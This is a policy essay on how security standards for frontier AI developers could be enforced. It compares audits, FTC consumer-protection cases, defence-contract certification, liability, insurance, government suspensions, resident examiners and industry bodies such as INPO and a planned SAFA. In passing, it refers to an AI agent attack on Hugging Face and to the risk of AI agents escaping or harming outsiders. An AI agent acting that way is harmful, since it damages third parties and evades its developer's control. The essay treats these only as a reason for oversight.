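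The legal defence in SB 813 would give companies, including those that would never volunteer, a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the easiest certifier. Brundage and colleagues are wary of such bargains and warn that broad legal protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified people would be worse for almost everyone than no bargain. As a safeguard, they prefer a private, non-profit version of the PCAOB for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also have a second team repeat an audit to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. To limit capture, people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold many of its board seats, and several governments could appoint members.

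Companies may object that an oversight body would be slow and add to their costs, and the PCAOB's record partly supports this. The current alternative is for each developer to pick its evaluator, negotiate the terms and decide when to repeat the evaluation.

### Auditors as a way in

Every auditor is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. This risk is greater in AI security than in most audits, because an AAL-3 auditor may need access to the weights, and RAND's SL3 allows at most 20 people to copy them. An audit team of 15 with full access could raise that number from 20 to 35.

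Auditors can check most claims about security without access to the model. To check who can copy the weights, an auditor needs the access rules, the logs and a test account, all of which she can examine on the company's premises without taking anything away. For audits that do involve the model, researchers have tried software that runs agreed tests inside a sealed part of a chip, so that the auditor never holds the model and the company never sees the auditor's questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have taken part in such trials, but only with small systems that no customer uses.

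Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could let a company prove that a statement about its system is true without revealing anything else about the system. These proofs are still too slow for frontier models. They also can't replace a person who asks questions, because a company can only prove statements that someone thought to write down in advance.

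## Enforcing higher standards through promises, contracts, liability and state power

An auditor may report that 300 people can copy a developer's best model, but she cannot make the company restrict access. Promises, contracts, liability and state power can attach consequences to such a failure. They differ in who notices it, what the consequences are, and whether they cover security measures that no statute requires.

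| Instrument | Who detects a failure | Sanction | Reach beyond the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Staff, auditors, investigators | A binding order, then fines for breaking it | Only what the company promised |
| Contract | The customer, if it may inspect | Lost business, damages | Whatever both sides agreed |
| Liability | The victim | Damages | Any conduct a court finds careless |
| Insurance | The insurer, before selling cover or paying a claim | Higher price, or no cover | Whatever the insurer asks for |
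| Emergency state power | Officials | Immediate withdrawal of a model | Wide, with few stated limits |
| Resident examiner | An official working inside the company | Depends on the law behind her | Depends on the standard she applies |

### When a broken promise becomes an offence

A stranger usually can't sue a company for breaking a promise it made to the public, but some of these promises are still legally enforceable. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois make it illegal for a frontier developer to break its own published framework. Under consumer protection law, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices.

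If a developer told business customers that only 20 people could copy its model weights when 300 could, the FTC could act without showing that anyone had stolen the weights. A deception claim would be much harder to make if the developer had said nothing about access.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, although Wyndham's privacy policy claimed industry-standard protection. The FTC sued in 2012, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could also treat poor security as an unfair practice, even if the company had promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This test resembles the Hand formula, and it could apply to an AI developer that made no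 security promises.

The sanctions are slow because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. Orders also have to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain a reasonable security programme, because the order did not say clearly what the company had to do.

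Vague pledges, such as Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for OpenAI's embedded evaluators, cause the same difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations OpenAI chose seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to others. Many researchers think the company broke its word, but an FTC lawyer would have to show what "employee-like" meant to a reasonable customer and why it mattered to a purchase.

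The Cato Institute argues that publishing the September accord at the White House gave the FTC a way to punish signatories that break it. It also asks which agency would decide whether internal controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. The promise to hire an outside auditor is easier to enforce, because a company either has one or does not. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire one.

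A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did when it announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause. Customers who read the new policy could not easily claim that the old one still misled them. Deception law punishes companies more readily for hiding a change than for publishing a weaker policy.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry concerns allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A day later, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

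In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed with the agency. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed source, reports that the FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials. Both kinds of document would be useful in a deception case, which requires evidence of what a company said and what it did.

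In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own commitments (ARI, 2026). The FTC can use the subpoenas to find out, but only for the companies and period it investigates. Its independence is also open to question because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House task force.

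States can bring similar cases. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October over harm to minors borrowed a consumer-protection approach from New Mexico's case against Meta. With several enforcers, a company is less likely to escape enforcement because one agency loses interest. But consumer law protects customers better than it protects others, and Hugging Face had not relied on anything OpenAI told its customers.

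### Why companies gain by promising less

If the law punishes only broken promises, a careful company has a reason to make weak ones. Suppose a developer lets 20 people copy its weights and expects a mistake to push that number higher in one year out of ten. If it promises a limit of 20 and each breach brings a $1 million fine, the promise costs it an average of $100,000 a year. If it promises a limit of 100, it pays almost nothing and its security stays the same. It will choose the stricter promise only if that brings in more than $100,000 a year in extra business.

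Raising the fine to $10 million per breach makes the problem worse. The strict promise then costs $1 million a year on average, so more companies will choose the loose one. Outsiders learn less about actual security as a result, because the published limit no longer reflects what companies do.

If a statute allowed no more than 20 people to copy the weights of the most capable models, a developer that exceeded the limit would face a fine whatever it had promised, so it would gain nothing by promising a limit of 100 instead. A developer that let 300 people copy the weights would be breaking the law even if it described its policy honestly.

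A legal minimum does not encourage companies to exceed it. A developer that could manage with only ten people able to copy its model weights would still hesitate to promise that limit. Legislators could reduce that reluctance by setting heavy penalties for failing to meet the minimum and light ones for a company that misses its own stricter target and promptly reports it. They would also have to update the minimum, because companies could otherwise cite an outdated number as proof of adequate care.

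### Contracts and the defence industry's certificates

Customers can use contracts to demand security that no law requires. For example, a bank that buys access to a model can insist on limits on who reads its data, notice of incidents within a day, a right to inspect, and a right to end the contract if the developer breaches it. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties, according to the summary of Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

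Customers mostly bargain for their own interests, though. A bank worries about its own data and about losing a service it depends on. It has less reason to pay to protect the developer's weights, because much of the harm from their theft would fall on others. Cloud companies that host the weights could require stronger security, but they also want the developer's business. Few customers can threaten to leave when only a handful of companies offer models of similar quality.

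A government has more reason to bargain on the public's behalf, and the US Department of Defense has the most developed scheme. Since the end of 2017 it has required contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to meet the security requirements in NIST's SP 800-171. Contractors mostly assessed their own compliance, and many overstated it. The department therefore created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began adding to new contracts on 10 November 2025.

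- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and the contractor assesses itself every year.
- Level 2 has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Some contractors assess themselves, while others need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements against more capable attackers, and government staff do the assessment.

Under the 2025 rule, outside certificates become a common condition of Level 2 contracts in a phase starting on 10 November 2026. A company without the right certificate cannot win a contract that requires one, and this penalizes it faster than a lawsuit would.

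Most enforcement so far has come through the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from contractors that lie to get paid. Employees can start a case and keep part of the proceeds. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a whistleblower's case. In other settlements, Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024, and Raytheon and a related company paid $8.4 million in 2025. Because these cases settled, no court decided the extent of any wrongdoing.

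The record supports paying insiders to report, since they knew about problems that the scores did not show. It provides less evidence about whether certificates prevent theft, because the government did not have to prove that anyone had broken in.

Certification would have a narrow scope if applied to AI, because it covers only the systems that hold the department's information. A frontier developer could certify a separate network for Pentagon work and still let 300 people copy its weights elsewhere. The government would have to require protection for the weights in the contract, and it may lack the leverage to do so. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into its operations, which is about 1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion.

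### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Victims of a security breach can sue under tort law even without a contract, which makes it the natural remedy for Hugging Face. Under negligence, the developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

If victims always recover their losses, either rule makes it worthwhile for the developer with 300 copyists to close the gap. But victims often won't recover them, because they may never learn whose stolen model a criminal used, or they may run out of money before trial. Closing the gap costs the developer $5 million and spares it an expected loss of $2 million, so it gains only if it expects to pay more than $3 million, or 15%, of outsiders' $20 million in losses.

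Negligence and strict liability differ more once a developer has taken reasonable care. In the earlier $25 billion example, a developer that spends the socially optimal $306 million still leaves a 1.3% risk of theft, or about $300 million in expected losses to outsiders. Outsiders bear those losses under negligence, but the developer bears them under strict liability, so it also has a reason to train fewer dangerous models or run fewer dangerous tests. However, it may abandon work that would have done the public more good than harm. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding how much security was reasonable.

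Neither rule deals well with a catastrophe, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. Both also act after the harm.

A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it meets a stated standard. Ohio's 2018 law gives businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This protection can persuade companies to adopt a standard that no inspector enforces. But a safe harbour has little value unless companies fear being sued, and it can make security worse if the standard is weak.

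Suppose the developer with 300 copyists faces strict liability for everyone's losses and would therefore spend $5 million to close the gap. A legislature then grants full immunity to any developer that runs background checks on people with access. The checks cost $1 million and remove a quarter of the risk. The developer now spends $1 million, accepts $1.5 million in expected losses of its own, and has no financial reason to prevent the $15 million that outsiders still expect to lose. A better law would presume that a company meeting the standard had taken care, let victims rebut the presumption, and withdraw it when the company knew of a danger the standard did not cover.

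Several American proposals would widen liability. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act, from representatives of both parties, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill would closely fit the July attack, because Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI had been careless. A House Democrat has also circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

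### What insurers cover and exclude

An insurer that pays for breaches has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Insurers do little of this for frontier AI yet.

The insurance on sale mostly covers ordinary failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI models that perform worse than their makers promised, and the Canadian start-up Armilla began selling similar insurance with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties insurance for AI agents to tests against a standard it wrote. This is close to what advocates of insurance hope for, but a company that sells both the standard and the policy has an interest in customers passing.

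Larger insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, issued optional clauses that took effect in January 2026 and let insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. Ordinary cyber insurance may still pay for a break-in that an AI agent carries out, but since 2023 Lloyd's has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

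Nobody publishes the price of insuring a frontier developer against the theft of its weights or the escape of its agents. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.2% of the $25 billion loss in the worked example.

Insurers have good reasons for caution. They set prices from past losses, and there are few to study. One flaw in a widely used model could also cause thousands of customers to claim on the same day, whereas fires and thefts are mostly independent. Insurers can therefore do more to improve everyday security than to prevent the worst outcomes. A legislature could require developers to carry a minimum amount of cover, but if no insurer would sell it, the requirement would act as a ban.

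### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stayed out of use for nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The National Law Review instead attributes the withdrawal to an executive order. Export controls are the more plausible basis, because the executive order signed that month asks companies to cooperate voluntarily and expressly does not require a permit.

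That order, number 14409 of 2 June, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework by early August and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether a company had taken part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the review productive.

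A government order suspending a model is the fastest of these sanctions. The FTC was still gathering documents months after it began its inquiry, while export controls cut off every customer's access to a model at once. Speed matters because AI agents can do damage within hours, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

The suspension also harmed customers who had done nothing wrong. De Mooy, a policy consultant, points out that universities, health systems and banks build on these models, and that customers discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier. The government had published no criteria for the decision and defined no process for reinstating a model. The Cato Institute warns that such wide discretion invites abuse, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as evidence.

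Arbitrary suspensions also make the power less effective at raising security standards. If nobody knows what triggered a suspension, a rival developer cannot tell what to fix to avoid one. It might reasonably conclude that good relations with the White House would protect it better than an isolated network.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secret framework. It argues that the science of testing AI is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the framework's real use is to show the government early what new models can do. Some of that knowledge helps with both cyberattack and defence, and governments normally keep such knowledge private.

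This justifies secrecy about test methods, but hardly about which models the government will review or how long a review may take. De Mooy notes that the US government published the key lengths that triggered encryption controls while keeping its methods classified. She wants a public threshold, written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power. Release by default is risky because an understaffed office could run out of time on the most complicated model, but officials could still stop that model if they named a law that allowed it.

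### Examiners who work inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the short paper with the figure on Pentagon spending, circulated anonymously in Washington in November 2026. Its central idea is to station a team of federal examiners permanently at each company that develops the most advanced models.

The government would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each level. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would do this within six months, based on how the United States classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. While a model was still in development, examiners with full access to buildings and models would check whether its safeguards matched its hazard level and protected it from theft and misuse. The examiners would have no say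 in content moderation or business decisions.

The government would choose these examiners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic selected their own evaluators. The examiners would apply a standard that the company did not write, so they could object to the 300 copyists even if the company's framework permitted them. The paper also covers protecting the model, which OpenAI's four evaluation agreements do not.

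The paper models its examiners on those in banking and nuclear power, whose record is mixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and limits how long each may stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Bank supervisors identified serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023 but did not force the bank to correct them in time. In its own review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the usual number for similar banks.

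The paper proposes that examiners "identify and address" risks but does not say whether they could stop a training run. It proposes liability for concealing risks, ignoring warnings or misrepresenting a system in the part about military and intelligence uses, so this liability may not cover a model for ordinary customers. It also does not explain who would hire enough qualified examiners or how to stop spies from recruiting them, a risk that also applies to auditors.

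In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet government standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release but rely on independent organisations for testing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September proposed overriding them in exchange for a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

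Some developers support parts of this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November, which includes embedded evaluators and a government power to block models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. Until someone defines "secure", that requirement could be interpreted in very different ways.

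Legislation will be difficult even with this support. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need some Republican votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. States may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

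Hashim and colleagues see timing as the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, the government could stop a model about a year and a half before the standards that should govern such orders took effect.

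## Enforcing higher standards through industry bodies

Federal standards for AI are at least a year and a half away, so developers may have to set their own until then. Competitors have a reason to hold one another to shared standards when a failure at one company harms them all.

Suppose the developer whose 300 employees can copy its best model is one of five companies with the same gap. Closing the gap costs each company $5 million a year and prevents $2 million of its own expected losses. Suppose also that a theft at any of the five would provoke a political reaction that costs each of them $100 million. If each gap carries a 2% yearly chance of theft, it adds another $2 million a year to every company's expected losses. A company that closes its gap alone saves $4 million, less than the $5 million cost. If all five close their gaps, each saves $12 million for the same cost.

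Such an agreement needs enforcement, because a member that cheats saves $1 million a year. If inspectors catch half of the cheats each year, the penalty must exceed $2 million to deter cheating. The members also have no financial reason to count outsiders' losses. If closing each gap cost $15 million, they would leave the gaps open, even though each one would expose outsiders to an expected loss of $20 million a year. An industry body can therefore raise security above the level that companies choose alone, but probably not to the social optimum.

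### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the electric utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The utilities feared that another accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere, a fear reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

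About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, traditionally for around two weeks. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, who watch the staff at work, interview them and look for bad habits that a check of documents would miss. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It tells the company's chief executive the grade but doesn't make it public. According to Rees, INPO also showed the grades to the other chief executives at a yearly meeting.

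Secrecy encourages staff to speak openly, but it prevents outsiders from checking INPO's work. A consumer group sued for copies of INPO's reports on safety incidents, which INPO had voluntarily given to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them confidential.

The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident at one plant exhausts that plant's insurance, every operator may have to pay more than $150 million per reactor towards the victims' claims.

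INPO cannot close a nuclear plant, but the NRC can, and INPO's peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania worked much better once the NRC had used that power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's president resigned in early 1988.

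American nuclear plants improved a great deal after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the end of the 1990s it had fewer than one. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s on. No American reactor has had a comparable accident since.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every plant joined, so there is no group of non-members to compare. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, some weak plants closed, and electricity markets began to reward plants that ran reliably. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO's teams and the NRC's resident inspectors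 had both missed the corrosion for years. The record supports INPO as an addition to a strong regulator but provides no evidence about how INPO would do without one.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Canadian producers created a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and other subjects. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider verified it, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

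Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and counted a plant as cleaner than its peers if it emitted less than expected for its size and industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

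Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants and better-known names were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than for its discipline. The study measured reported emissions, so it could not show whether members became better at preventing accidents.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), tried to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion paper found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. The difference makes economic sense, because a company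 pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes but for little of the harm from its routine emissions. An AI industry body might similarly do more to prevent theft from its members than to prevent their AI agents from harming outsiders.

In the mid-2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors. Martina Vidovic, Magali Delmas and Neha Khanna later compared plants before and after the change and found little sign that certification had reduced members' pollution. This is not very surprising, because the certificate covered a company's management system and did not require any particular cut in emissions.

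### Brokers and payment cards

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public must by law join it. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

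FINRA still missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside its jurisdiction. Its power to expel members also has legal limits, because a private body that uses power on the government's behalf needs government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

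The payment card standard, which Target had met on paper shortly before its 2013 breach, has no comparable supervisor. In 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up the council that maintains it. The council approves assessors, while the card companies enforce the rules through contracts with banks, which pass fines on to shops. A shop that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. This is a powerful threat, but weak inspections can undermine it, as when six scanning services certified a shop with major flaws.

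| Body | Who inspects | Harshest sanction | Regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Teams that include staff from other plants | Loss of membership, and with it the mutual insurance | The NRC, which can shut a plant |
| Responsible Care, before certification | The member itself | Expulsion, in theory | None for the programme's codes |
| FINRA | Its own examiners | Expulsion from the industry | The SEC |
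| Payment card standard | Approved assessors, scanners or the shop itself | Loss of card payments | None |

The stronger industry bodies inspect members closely, can cost them a lot of money, and have a regulator's backing. Companies have a reason to accept this when one company's failure harms them all, but that isn't enough alone. After Bhopal, chemical companies shared a bad reputation but still tolerated one another's failures.

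### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his "FINRA for AI" with Dario Amodei's wish for a federal agency that could block a model from its first day. Also in July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a version of the FINRA model.

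The fullest account of the plan for an AI safety organization is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry first.

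The three companies tentatively call their version the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 lists four planned functions:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accredit auditors

The founders have not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself, as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, to run SAFA, and have contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden.

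Membership is also undecided. SAFA would write the tests that determine which models count as "frontier". Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

As of early December 2026, SAFA is best described as a plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Neither article supports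 claims that it is already operating.

The founders already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they set up with Microsoft in 2023. It publishes guidance and helps members share information about threats, but it doesn't inspect members or punish them. One person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public worry about a risk by creating another organisation. SAFA will deserve that criticism if it does little more than the forum.

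Other critics worry that it will do too much. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. He competes with the founders, but his questions are fair, because a costly test could keep smaller rivals out of the market. Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

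### Antitrust limits on cooperation

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the laboratories that working together could bring scrutiny from regulators.

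A good purpose is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices led to unsafe buildings. Ten years later the Court held that antitrust law could apply to a steel company that had helped pack a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. Cohere could bring a similar complaint if SAFA's founders wrote a safety test that shut out open models without good technical reasons.

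The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A rule that no more than 20 employees may copy a model's weights doesn't limit any company's output or prices, so a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason. A joint delay in releasing models carries much more legal risk because it withholds a product from customers. One writer in Lawfare thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

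Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt only the sharing of threat information. The Justice Department and the FTC could also issue guidance, as proposed in Lawfare, saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

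FINRA avoids much of this problem because a government agency, the SEC, supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's authority over fixed commissions protected stock exchanges from an antitrust suit. By giving up federal oversight, SAFA's founders lose legal protection as well as a source of credibility.

### How SAFA compares with its models

One AI developer's failure can harm the others to some extent. Australia, for example, plans to regulate every frontier developer in its market after a breach by one company's agent. But AI developers compete far more than the utilities did in 1979, when most utilities had a local monopoly and lost nothing by teaching one another. A rival's disaster could bring Anthropic or Google new customers as well as new rules. The founders therefore share the strongest interest in preventing failures that would lead to regulation of them all.

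SAFA would cover less of its industry than INPO, which includes every American reactor operator. SAFA may start without Meta, and Chinese developers have little reason to join. If a strict standard slows only the members, they will want to loosen it.

Inspection could become SAFA's strength if it accredits good auditors and lets them examine the whole company. The reported plans cover model testing in much more detail, but testing models would not reveal that 300 people can copy the weights. Elon Musk has suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. This resembles INPO's use of staff from other plants, but reactor operators had fewer secrets to protect. A laboratory that let a rival's engineers inspect its network could expose its research to them, so neutral inspectors bound by confidentiality would be safer.

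SAFA also has not publicly described its enforcement powers. It could create such powers by contract. For example, each member could deposit money that it would lose if an inspector found a serious violation, or the companies that supply computing power could refuse service to a developer that broke the rules, as the card companies do. But several of those suppliers also own or invest in frontier developers, and a joint refusal to serve a competitor would raise another antitrust problem.

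The federal regulator that would back up industry enforcement is weak. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026), and its testing is voluntary. The White House accord that companies signed in September has no legal force, though the signatories committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). The European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model, and New York's new office will soon be able to make rules. For now, a SAFA member that ignored its peers would face a greater threat of enforcement from the European Commission than from the US federal government.

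These weaknesses matter less for cheap controls than for expensive ones. In the example of the five companies, a deposit of a few million dollars would stop a member from breaking the rules on access to its weights. But suppose breaking a SAFA rule let a company release a model six weeks before its rivals and win $400 million in business. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million, and few companies would volunteer to give a private body the power to impose it. Amodei, whose company is one of SAFA's founders, wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).
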